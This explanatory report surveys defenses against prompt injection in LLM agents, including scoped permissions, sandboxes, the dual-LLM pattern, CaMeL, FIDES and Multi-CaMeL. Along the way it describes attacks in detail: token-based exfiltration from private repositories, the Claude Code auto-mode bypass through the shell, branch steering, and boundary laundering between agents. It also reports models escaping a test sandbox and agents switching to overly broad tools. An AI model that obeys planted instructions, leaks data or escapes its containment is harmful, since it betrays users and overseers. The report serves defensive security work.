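A system can get closer to the best case by issuing permissions when the request arrives. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants tables from two PDFs and one new issue in a named GitHub repository. A model proposes a short-lived, single-use permission to create that issue, and ordinary code checks that the permission doesn't exceed what the user authorized. Hidden text in a PDF cannot add a second repository, because permissions can only narrow the user's request.

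Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from existing benchmarks, and their checker accepted none that it should have refused. They have not yet measured attack success in full runs or tested attackers who adapt to the system. Users have to be explicit about files and destinations, and the prototype grants no authority based on pasted documents of uncertain origin.

Designers who give an agent broad access may not be able to trust it to choose the least powerful tool that suffices. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models on tasks for which a less powerful tool was enough. Most used more powerful tools than they needed at a noticeable rate, though the best models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, did so less than 10% of the time. After a tool failed, many agents moved quickly to broader tools instead of trying another narrow one.

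### Credentials and read-only access

An agent often inherits a person's credentials, which were meant for someone who can judge when to use them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorized there. Alhindi notes that in the GitHub case, the agent's access token worked for every repository its owner could open. An issue in a public repository could therefore direct the agent to private ones. A token for the public repository alone would have blocked the theft, but this approach requires a separate token for each repository, and some tasks that span several would fail.

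Making a credential expire quickly limits how long a thief can use a stolen copy, but an agent hijacked by prompt injection can misuse a valid credential immediately. A designer can keep the credential away from the agent by putting it inside a separate tool that makes permitted requests on the agent's behalf. The attacker can still misuse those requests, but cannot copy the credential and use it elsewhere.

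OpenAI's Atlas browser has a "logged out mode", which Willison praises, where the agent works without the user's credentials. A prompt injection therefore can't reach the user's accounts. The agent can still research products in this mode, but it can't check the user's orders.

Read-only access prevents an agent from deleting or altering records, and it suits jobs such as research and reporting. The agent can still leak what it reads if it has a tool that sends email or opens web addresses, because it can put the data in the message or the address. For agents that need to make changes, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a guide to running agents on server clusters, recommends turning changes into proposals that a person can review and reverse. The user then has to wait for each review.

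### Sandboxes and outbound network limits

Coding agents need different treatment because they run programs that nobody can list in advance. A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a container or virtual machine, where a program can reach only the files and network routes that the operator provides. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends short-lived sandboxes with no credentials that a program could read. An attacker who takes over the agent then can't reach the user's other files and passwords.

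The sandbox doesn't protect what the operator puts inside it. An agent that works on a confidential project needs the project's code, and an attacker can use an injection to steal that code if the network is open. The user also has to set up the environment and do without whatever it lacks, such as local programs and logged-in accounts.

With an outbound allowlist, ordinary code outside the agent blocks connections to any destination the operator has not approved. This prevents the agent from sending data directly to an attacker's server, whatever method it tries, but it also blocks legitimate requests, such as downloading an unfamiliar software library or opening a newly published page. Operators then have to decide which destinations to add.

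An agent can still leak data through an approved destination. The GitHub attack published private data on GitHub, so an allowlist that included GitHub would not have stopped it. Limiting an agent to specific web addresses is stricter. Claude's chat assistant can fetch only addresses that the user typed or that its search tool returned, so an injection shouldn't be able to make it fetch an invented address containing private data. Willison (2026) admired this design, but reported in July that Ayush Paul had found a flaw in it.

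The software that enforces the limit can also have flaws. Alhindi cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment through a flaw in the package proxy, the only route out that the environment allowed.

Operators who can remove private data may not need strict network limits. In *Code research projects with async coding agents like Claude Code and Codex*, Willison gives his agents full network access in new repositories that contain nothing sensitive, so the agents can install any software they need and fetch data from the web. This is a good tradeoff for the user, although a hijacked agent could still use the open network to send spam or attack other people's systems.

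### When a general tool undoes a removal

Removing a tool achieves little if another tool can do the same job. A shell can usually fetch web pages, delete files and send data, so an agent with a shell and an open network can still do these things without a dedicated web tool. A programming language such as Python is nearly as general.

Users often grant this access without realizing how much it includes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 5% of active command-line users of the company's coding agent had allowed it to run any shell command without asking. Another 43% had allowed it to run an interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent.

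In auto mode, a classifier checks the agent's tool calls and blocks those that look dangerous, so the user doesn't have to approve each action. Auto mode does not apply broad interpreter permissions, because they would let commands skip the check. It became the default for new sessions on several plans in August.

Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi, showed that an attacker could still get through. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026), he describes asking the agent to summarize a web page. When its dedicated tool for reading pages didn't work, the agent used its shell instead, and the session ended with the attacker's code running on the user's computer. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the 60–80% success rate that Heaton reported came from three versions of the attack, each tried five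 times.

Restricting or removing the page-reading tool would not have helped, because the agent could reach the same site through the shell. A network limit around the whole environment would have applied to both the tool and the shell. Rehberger recommends running coding agents in a sandbox that has restricted outbound access and contains no personal files or credentials. By his account, Anthropic replied that the behavior was working as designed and that auto mode was not a security guarantee. In its announcement, Anthropic also acknowledges that auto mode does not eliminate risk.

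Fifteen attempts are too few to estimate how often such attacks work in general. *Defending Your Agents Against Adversarial Trajectory Guidance (And Other Gnarly Things)* (fatherlinux, September 2026) described a failed attempt to reproduce the result. The attacker's code did not run in any of the eight trials, because the model noticed the problem each time. But the attacker's files reached the computer in six of them, which left the model's judgment as the main protection.

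Willison (2026) added the correction that the agent had not followed any malicious instructions from the website, so this wasn't prompt injection in the usual sense. The attacker had arranged the environment so that the agent's reasonable steps led to harm. A detector looking for planted instructions might have had nothing to find, but a limit on file and network access doesn't depend on how the attacker influenced the agent.

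An agent can also regain a capability that its designer meant to withhold by calling another agent. Willison describes an attack on Google's coding tool Antigravity in which a poisoned web page led the agent to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them out through a separate browser agent. The list of what an agent can reach therefore has to include everything that the agents it can call can reach.

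### Splitting one agent into several

A designer can divide a job so that no single agent has a dangerous combination of access. One agent might read email while another makes payments. The separation fails if the first agent can pass an attacker's text to the second.

Alhindi tested this with a simulated accounts department of five agents. One read supplier emails, one checked invoices, one approved payments, one made them, and a coordinator managed the work and the bank's list of payees. Every agent satisfied the Rule of Two by itself, but the team did not. To find such cases, Alhindi draws a graph of which agents can pass text to which others. The team breaks the rule if

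some agent in both R(U) and R(P) can change state or send data out

where R(U) is the set of agents that untrusted text can reach and R(P) is the set that private data can reach. Four of the five agents met this condition.

Alhindi then sent the team an email from a supplier's usual address, with a genuine invoice and a planted instruction to change the supplier's bank account. The instruction reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and the coordinator changed the account in 7 of those. No money went to the attacker during the test, but later payments would have gone to the new account.

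The repair replaced the email-reading agent with an ordinary program that extracts four fields from each invoice: its number, the order number, the supplier and the total. In another 40 runs, the instruction reached no agent and no account changed. The results come from one attack on one team, but the graph explains the difference, since the repaired team has no path from the full email to any model. The repaired team is less flexible, because a program like this can't handle a supplier's unusual request or summarize a complaint.

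When a model has to read untrusted text, the designer can limit what the model sends back. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports, which anyone can write. This agent sends each page to a second agent, which has no access to project files or the network and can return only one of three fixed words. A hostile page can therefore pass at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits to the first agent per call, as long as the call's timing and failures reveal nothing more. The page can still make the second agent return the wrong word, and the protection is lost if the first agent opens the page itself.

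## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans

Few jobs can be done by an agent that returns only three words. An email assistant, for example, has to handle whole paragraphs that strangers wrote. A designer can still protect the agent's choice of actions if the model that chooses them never reads the strangers' text.

### The dual-LLM pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed an assistant made of two language models and an ordinary program called the controller. The privileged model takes the user's request and decides which tools to use. The quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. The controller runs the tools and carries data between the models.

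Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`. The privileged model receives only that name, and requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as `$VAR2`, and notifies the privileged model that it is ready. The privileged model then writes a reply containing `$VAR2`, and the controller fills in the summary when it displays the reply.

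If the email contains an injection, the quarantined model may follow it, but it can only write text. That text never reaches the privileged model, so it can't trigger a tool call. Willison allows one exception, for answers the controller can check against a fixed list, like the three permitted words in the bug-report example.

An attacker can still influence what the user reads. The summary might persuade the user to paste private data into a website. The controller also has to block links and images that could carry data out. The pattern assumes that the user's request contains no text from strangers. Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes the protection.

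### Six patterns and the tasks they rule out

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes the dual-LLM pattern and five related designs. All six are designed to make it impossible for untrusted input to trigger a consequential action, and all leave the agent unable to do some tasks as a result.

In the action-selector pattern, the model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never receives the results. This is enough for a shop's chatbot that sends customers a link to their last order, but not for an assistant that sorts a folder of downloads by subject, because some model has to read the files.

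With plan-then-execute, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any data. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the list has one call to read the calendar and one to email the boss's address. An injection in a calendar entry can rewrite the body of the email, but it can't change the recipient or add a third call. A data analyst's assistant can't use this pattern if it has to look at the result of one database query to decide whether it needs another. The pattern also gives weak protection when the tools are broad. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a plan to find some files and move them could end with sensitive files on a public drive, if an injection can affect which files the agent looks for and where it puts them.

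The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate model that has no tools and can return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no. A second step combines the answers. An agent can use this pattern to pick out the month's invoices from a folder and email them to the accounts department. A malicious file can trick the model that reads it into counting it as an invoice, but it can't affect how the agent treats any other file, as long as the final step attaches the files without reading them. The same pattern can rank job applicants on fixed criteria, but it can't produce a free-form comparison of the best ones.

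The dual-LLM pattern suits a booking assistant, whose quarantined model can rate each hotel's description against the traveler's wishes. It is a poor fit for a coding agent that learns an unfamiliar library from tutorials. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that the quarantined model could convert the documentation into a strict list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters, but the coding agent would then lose the explanations and examples. Willison (2025) doubted that even this was safe, because a 30-character name could still read as a destructive command.

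Code-then-execute replaces the list of tool calls with a program, which can include loops and conditions. It can therefore handle a request to tell the user's regular collaborators about a vacation, where the number of emails depends on what the program finds. A request to carry out whatever steps a document lists is still unsafe, because the document's author would decide what the agent does.

Context minimization mainly protects against injections in the user's own message. The system uses the message to look something up, then deletes the message before a model writes the answer. A chatbot for medication leaflets can find the relevant passage and summarize it without seeing the question again. But a chatbot that explains a doctor's diagnosis can't relate the explanation to what the patient said, because the patient's message has been deleted. The lookup is still open to attack, since a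 user could phrase a question so that the chatbot leaves out a warning.

### How CaMeL handles a request

Fixing the plan in advance doesn't protect the values that pass through it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and says the notes from that meeting contain the document's name and Bob's email address. Under the dual-LLM pattern, the quarantined model extracts both from the notes. Someone who can edit the notes can make it return a different address, and the assistant will then send the document there while following its plan exactly. Willison (2025) acknowledged in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that this flaw in his design was new to him.

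The example comes from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), in which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced a system called CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". CaMeL is a code-then-execute design that also checks where each value came from and where it is going. Its planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python. For Bob's document, the program would look roughly like this:

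```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes, type=Email)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs the program. When a line sends a question to the quarantined model, the interpreter accepts only an answer of the type the program specifies, so the third line can produce only an email address.

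The interpreter tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it, and a value computed from other values inherits their restrictions. The address's tag therefore shows that it came from the meeting notes.

Each tool has a policy, written as a short Python function. Before a tool call, the interpreter gives the policy the call's arguments and their tags, and the policy allows or denies the call. The table shows how Bob's request is handled under a policy that lets the agent email a file only to people who are allowed to read it.

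| Step | Genuine notes | Notes edited by an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Write the program | Five calls | The same five calls |
| Extract the document's name | The document Bob requested | Any name the attacker chooses |
| Extract the address | Bob's address | The attacker's address |
| Fetch the file | The requested document | The file the attacker named |
| Check the policy and send | Allowed if Bob may read the document | Denied, or referred to the user |

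The attacker can still do some harm. If they change the document's name but not Bob's address, this policy will let the agent send Bob the wrong file, as long as Bob is allowed to read it. They can also make the task fail by removing the name from the notes.

The policy also blocks the user's genuine request if nobody has yet given Bob access to the document, because the interpreter can't distinguish a real address in the notes from a planted one. Willison describes a simpler policy that allows email to trusted addresses and asks the user to approve any others.

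The design also improves privacy. The planning model never receives the notes or the document, so the company that runs it doesn't either. The quarantined model's task is easier, so a small model on the user's own computer may be good enough for it.

### What the guarantee covers

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control flow, meaning which calls run and under what conditions, from data flow, meaning the values those calls use. Planning before reading protects the control flow. An injection can't add a call to the program, but it can affect which branch runs. CaMeL protects the data flow only as well as its policies and tags do.

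To measure how much planning first and policies each contribute, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, sorted the 144 pairs of user task and attack in AgentDojo's banking tests into two groups. In 97 pairs, the attack needs a tool call that a program for the user's task would never include, such as a payment when the user wants a summary of recent transactions. Planning first should block these attacks without any policy. In the other 47, the program already contains the calls the attacker needs, so the defense depends on the policies.

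Garby and colleagues then ran CaMeL with two planning models. 5 of 622 completed attacks succeeded with the policies switched off, and none of 588 did with them on. But in runs without attacks, the policies cut task success from about 70% to 37.5%, because they forbade steps that many tasks required.

The CaMeL paper reports a much smaller loss on the whole benchmark. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack with OpenAI's o3 model, against 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. An earlier version of the CaMeL paper gave the success rate as 67%, the figure cited by Tallam and Miller (2025) in *Operationalizing CaMeL*.

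Other researchers have not matched that task success. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, tests CaMeL's released code on all of AgentDojo through an adapter.

| Test of CaMeL | Task success, no attack | Task success, under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' own result, o3 | Not given here | 77% | None within the threat model |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, GPT-5.2, policies off | 67% | 71% | 1 of 240 |
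| Garby and colleagues, banking, GPT-5.2, policies on | 38% | 30% | 0 of 231 |
| *SecureClaw*, all four environments | 30% | 31% | 0 of 629 |

The tests used different models and setups, and the banking tests have only 16 user tasks, so the margins of error are wide. Even so, an operator who installs CaMeL and writes strict policies should probably not expect the agent to complete 77% of tasks. The security results are more consistent, but they come from AgentDojo's supplied attacks, which nobody adapted to CaMeL.

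Garby and colleagues report that two injections were counted as successful in the designers' own tests. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment as instructed by a document, and the attacker had changed the document. The designers place this outside their threat model because the agent did what the user asked. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's automatic check wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack.

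Garby and colleagues built an agent that recovers much of the lost task success. Its planning model can approve in advance a particular untrusted value, such as an account number from a bill the user wants to pay, for use in a particular step. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75% of the banking tasks. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both in a task where the user had asked the agent to follow payment instructions in a file. The planning model could still approve untrusted values too freely.

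### Checking the program before it runs

Because CaMeL writes the whole program in advance, other software can inspect it before the agent does anything. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, do this with a model checker, a tool that examines every path a simplified version of a program could take. They express rules in temporal logic, which describes what must hold over time. A rule that the agent may never send money to an untrusted recipient, or in an amount from an untrusted source, looks like this:

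AG(send_money → ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path", and "tainted" means the value came from untrusted content. The checker can also enforce rules about the whole task, which are hard to express in CaMeL's policies because each policy applies to one call at a time. For example, a security team might require an agent that opens an incident ticket to eventually resolve it.

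If a program breaks a rule, the checker produces an example path that breaks it, which the planning model uses to repair the program. This avoids running a long task that would fail at the end, such as one that disconnects a computer from the network without the required approval. But the checker simplifies loops, so it rejects some safe programs. Rules that depend on actual values also still need CaMeL's checks during the run.

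### Side channels, policies and corrupted text

A program can reveal private data through its behavior without sending the data to anyone. Tallam and Miller describe three such side channels. If a program fetches a web page once for each unit of a private number, the site's owner can learn the number by counting the visits. If a program stops with an error only when some private fact is true, anyone who can see the error learns the answer to one yes-or-no question, and twenty such answers can identify one value among a million. The time a program takes to run can also depend on private data.

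Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers demonstrated some side channels against their own system, although Tallam and Miller fault CaMeL for overlooking side channels. The attacker doesn't write the program, so these leaks occur only when a user's request naturally leads to a program that allows them. Designers can limit repetitions, combine repeated calls into one, or block consequential actions inside a loop whose length depends on private data. The last measure would also stop an agent from emailing each person on a private list.

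Garby and colleagues found two faults in CaMeL's tracking. The first is that the interpreter updates a variable's tag only when it runs a line that changes the variable. If a private condition makes it skip that line, the variable keeps its public tag even though its value now reveals the condition. Computer scientists have known about this problem since the 1970s. The second fault is that the code that lets the planning model retry after a failure runs outside the interpreter. Nothing tracks what each failure reveals, so repeated attempts can leak a secret one bit at a time. CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is complete. Garby and colleagues wrote their own agent in a language whose interpreter they showed to be free of such faults with a computer-checked proof.

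The designers say another important limitation is the work of writing and maintaining policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still finds it hard to think through such rules and worries about asking ordinary users to do it. A large company might have hundreds of tools, each with its own policy function. Tallam and Miller expect these policies to become inconsistent. They recommend keeping shared rules in one place and reserving the strictest checks for actions that are irreversible or visible outside the company.

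CaMeL also doesn't stop an attacker from corrupting what the user reads. If a PDF contains a line telling the reader to forward the file to an outside address, the quarantined model may repeat it in a summary, and the user may take it for advice from the assistant. Tallam and Miller propose scanning the agent's output for suspicious text. That scanner is also a content detector, so a designer who assumes every detector can be evaded can't rely on it.

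### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

Many jobs are hard to plan in advance. A person investigating a billing complaint might open an invoice, notice a reference to an old contract and look for that contract. An ordinary agent can do the same, but a CaMeL agent can take that step only if its planning model included it in the plan before the agent opened the invoice.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that this caused most of the task failures in its tests. In other cases, a tool couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the program kept running without detecting the substitution. The planning model also has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, so the researchers had to add a full description of the output format to every tool.

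Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where an unexpected pop-up or a page that fails to load can disrupt a plan. Their planning model writes a program with a branch for each foreseeable situation, and a quarantined model determines from the screen which one applies. The average program had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Roughly half of each program went unused in a given run.

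This recovered part of the lost performance. Foerster and colleagues report that the system kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. A task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the screen, the system solved 62 of 109 tasks by that measure, but only 31 on the first attempt. Using a different model to read the screen made little difference, so any improvement would have to come mostly from better planning models.

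More branches also give an attacker more to choose from. Foerster and colleagues call this kind of attack branch steering. In one example, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The program already contains a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. The researchers tried two checks, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and consulting a second model, but found attacks that got past both. They did not use CaMeL's policies, because a click at a given position might log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

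*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) confirms that trusted planning alone doesn't prevent these attacks. It presents COBRA, a system that adds limits on what the agent may do within each branch.

The hardest case is a request to follow instructions in a document, as in one of AgentDojo's banking tasks. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on it without policies, the planning model wrote a loop that read each instruction in the file and called whichever tool it named. This satisfied the rule that the plan must come first, but the file's author could still choose any tool in the loop. Two attacks succeeded this way. A policy can block the dangerous calls, but then the agent can't do what the user asked unless the user approves each step.

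### Several agents that communicate

CaMeL's protection can disappear when one agent gives work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, published in October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three CaMeL agents, in which an orchestrator instructed one agent that read a database and another that sent messages. A user asked the team to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

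The database agent and the orchestrator correctly treated the planted text as data and kept it out of their planning models' input. The orchestrator's program then put the summary into a request for the messaging agent to send it. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model processed the planted instruction and added the email to its program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

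If a team has at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted content, some user request will provably let that content influence an agent's plan. The proof assumes that agents can return a tool's output to their caller and can use one tool's output in a call to another tool or agent, which most useful agents can do.

Multi-CaMeL divides every message between agents into an instruction and a set of named values. The receiving agent's planning model receives the instruction and the names, while its program works with the values. In the Slack example, the instruction would be to send the attached summary to the named colleague. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The tags travel with the values, so the receiving agent can still apply policies to them.

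Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that divides each environment's tools among several agents. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models, with no policies in any of the setups.

| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | Each agent runs CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
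| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The difference between the last two columns comes from only about nine successful attacks, so the benchmark alone is weak evidence for multi-CaMeL. The stronger evidence is that all of those attacks used boundary laundering, which multi-CaMeL is built to prevent. The benchmark also used a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker who targeted the boundary between agents would probably succeed more often against ordinary CaMeL.

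On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Multi-CaMeL extends CaMeL's interpreter, so it has the same fault with skipped lines, and an instruction that depends on untrusted text in that way could still get through. It also covers only teams where each agent takes instructions from a single superior. Agents that share a memory or message each other freely would need a different way to keep instructions and data apart.

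## Labelling data by source and withdrawing tools after untrusted reads

An ordinary agent can follow up on something unexpected it reads, which a CaMeL agent can't easily do. A designer can keep that ability by letting the agent read untrusted content and then restricting what it does next. The program around the model records where each piece of data came from and refuses risky tool calls that untrusted content could have influenced.

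### Biba's rules and Denning's lattice

The approach goes back to Kenneth Biba, who in 1977 described how to protect data from improper changes by giving every program and every piece of data an integrity level. In the version that suits agents, a program that reads data below its own level drops to that level, and no program may write to anything above its level. Narisetty and colleagues apply these rules to an agent's tools. An agent starts out trusted, drops to untrusted when it opens a stranger's email, and then can't make a payment, because payments require a trusted agent. Both rules are necessary, because an agent that didn't drop could still pay whoever the email named, and dropping would have no effect if the agent could still write upward.

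Biba's rules protect data from tampering but don't keep it secret. A lattice of labels, which Dorothy Denning introduced to computer security in 1976, can track both. It puts the labels in order and has a rule for combining any two of them. The result is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. With two levels of integrity and two of confidentiality, the rule, written ⊔, gives

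trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

public ⊔ secret = secret

Suppose an agent writes a summary from the user's private notes (trusted, secret) and a web page (untrusted, public). The summary is untrusted and secret, so the agent shouldn't base a payment on it or send it to outsiders.

Designers can replace "public" and "secret" with lists of people. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't authorized to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. Only people who could read both emails may read a reply that draws on both:

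{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore has to ask Alex before it can send the reply to Marco. It wouldn't have to ask if Priya had copied Marco on the original email. The labels also catch ordinary mistakes like this one, where nobody is attacking the agent.

### How one email taints a whole context

A conventional program can keep a separate label for each variable. A language model reads its whole context at once, and any word in it could affect any word of the output. The safe choice is to give each output the combined label of everything in the context:

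label(output) = label₁ ⊔ label₂ ⊔ … ⊔ labelₙ

Combining labels never makes the result less restrictive. If one message is untrusted, so is every later output, including every tool call. An agent that reads nineteen emails from colleagues and one newsletter can't pay a bill afterward, even if the newsletter is harmless and unrelated to the bill.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues measured how this approach affects an agent's ability to complete tasks. They added labels and checks to an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o and gave it AgentDojo's tasks with no attacks. Task success fell from 99% to 38% in banking, from 93% to 20% in Slack and from 75% to 37% in the workspace environment. It did not fall in travel, where the policies let the agent use many of the tools after reading untrusted content.

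Some researchers have tried to reduce the number of labels an output inherits. One method looks for a few messages that are enough to produce a similar response, then regenerates the response from those messages alone, so it inherits only their labels. Another system, RTBAS, uses a model to judge which messages influenced a tool call. An attacker who can fool a detector might also fool that model, so a designer who assumes evasion can't rely on it.

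### How FIDES works

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps untrusted data out of the planning model's context until the model needs it. Its name stands for Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System. It handles each step as follows:

1. A tool returns data with integrity and confidentiality labels, which can differ between fields. The body of an email might be untrusted, while the time that the mail server recorded is trusted.
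2. FIDES compares each field's label with the label of the planning model's context. If adding the field would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can read the other fields.
3. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool without reading it. It can also send the variable to a quarantined model, as in the dual-LLM pattern, and the answer goes into a new variable.
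4. If the planning model needs to know what a variable contains, it can open it. The context then takes on the variable's label for the rest of the run.
5. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels of the call and its arguments against the tool's policy, and blocks the call if it breaks the policy.

Costa and colleagues use two basic policies. One allows a consequential action only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. The other allows data to leave through a channel only if

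R ⊆ S

where R is the set of people who can read the channel and S is the set of people who may read the data. This rule doesn't stop an injection from causing a message, but it limits what the message can reveal.

A policy can also set different trust requirements for each of a tool's arguments. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The planning model chooses the message tool and the recipient before it has read anything untrusted, and passes the summary as a variable. A policy that requires a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted message body allows the message, though an injection in one of the emails can still corrupt the summary.

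A task is harder to secure when its next step depends on what the emails say. If the user wants a calendar event whenever an email contains a meeting request, the planning model needs a yes-or-no answer about whether an email contains one. FIDES can limit the quarantined model to answering yes or no and record that limit in the answer's label. A policy can then let the agent create an event after the planning model reads the answer, because the answer gives an attacker control of only one bit. The quarantined model extracts the event's details into another variable, which the planning model never reads.

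An attacker can still decide whether an event appears and what it contains. If the planning model asked twenty such questions, an attacker could control twenty bits, so a careful policy would also limit how many it asks. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their tests because most AgentDojo tasks don't need them.

### What the tests of FIDES measured

The table shows results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The attack is a fixed one that comes with the benchmark, and task success was measured without attacks. The counts leave out cases that Costa and colleagues judged not to be real successes.

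| Setup | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent, checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| FIDES, checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Hiding untrusted data prevented most attacks even without checks, but 21 succeeded because the planning model could open a variable and then use any tool. Adding the checks stopped those 21. Averaged over the four environments, FIDES with checks completed 50% of tasks, against 42% for the ordinary agent with checks and 84% for the ordinary agent without them. With OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model, so part of the drop in task completion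 came from the model's weakness. Other failures were intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies forbid.

The zeros show only that the checks enforced the policies on correctly labeled data. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. As a result, no attack in the test could arrive in a field labeled trusted, but a real attacker might find one. The researchers also excluded attacks that only altered text and attacks whose actions the policy allowed, such as some Slack messages without links, so an attack could do harm without being counted.

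Costa and colleagues prove that the checks can stop secret data from flowing directly into a forbidden call. The proof doesn't cover what an attacker could infer from which calls the agent makes. CaMeL has the same side channel. Closing it would essentially mean banning outgoing calls after the agent has used any tool that might return a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

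Microsoft has since added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature. Its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts GitHub issues. A stranger's issue contains a hidden request to read a file of passwords and post it as a public comment. The agent can read the file, but doing so makes its context private. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it. If the issue asks the agent to overwrite a file, the framework blocks that too, because the context is untrusted. The framework hides untrusted text from the planning model by default. In this example the model reads the whole issue, but the checks on tool calls protect against the attack even if it deceives the model.

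### PlanTERS and the reference agent

A fence, a simpler form of the same defense, withdraws certain tools as soon as the agent reads untrusted content, without tracking individual values. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) proved that a fence prevents leaks under certain conditions, using a framework called PlanTERS ("plan-then-execute relative security").

A leak is hard to define because some agents are meant to share private data. For example, a calendar assistant that replies to meeting requests tells people when the user is available. A strict definition would count anything an attacker receives that depends on the user's private data as a leak, which would rule out this assistant.

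PlanTERS instead compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both follow the same plan under the same runtime monitor, but the reference agent's model never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is relatively secure if

leaks(real agent) ⊆ leaks(reference agent)

A leak here is a pair of possible secrets that the attacker can tell apart by sending the same content in two runs that differ only in the secret and observing different results. The calendar assistant passes even if an injection makes it send the calendar, because the attacker could have got the same calendar with a genuine meeting request. It fails if an injection makes it also send a password-reset code, because no email would make the reference agent do that.

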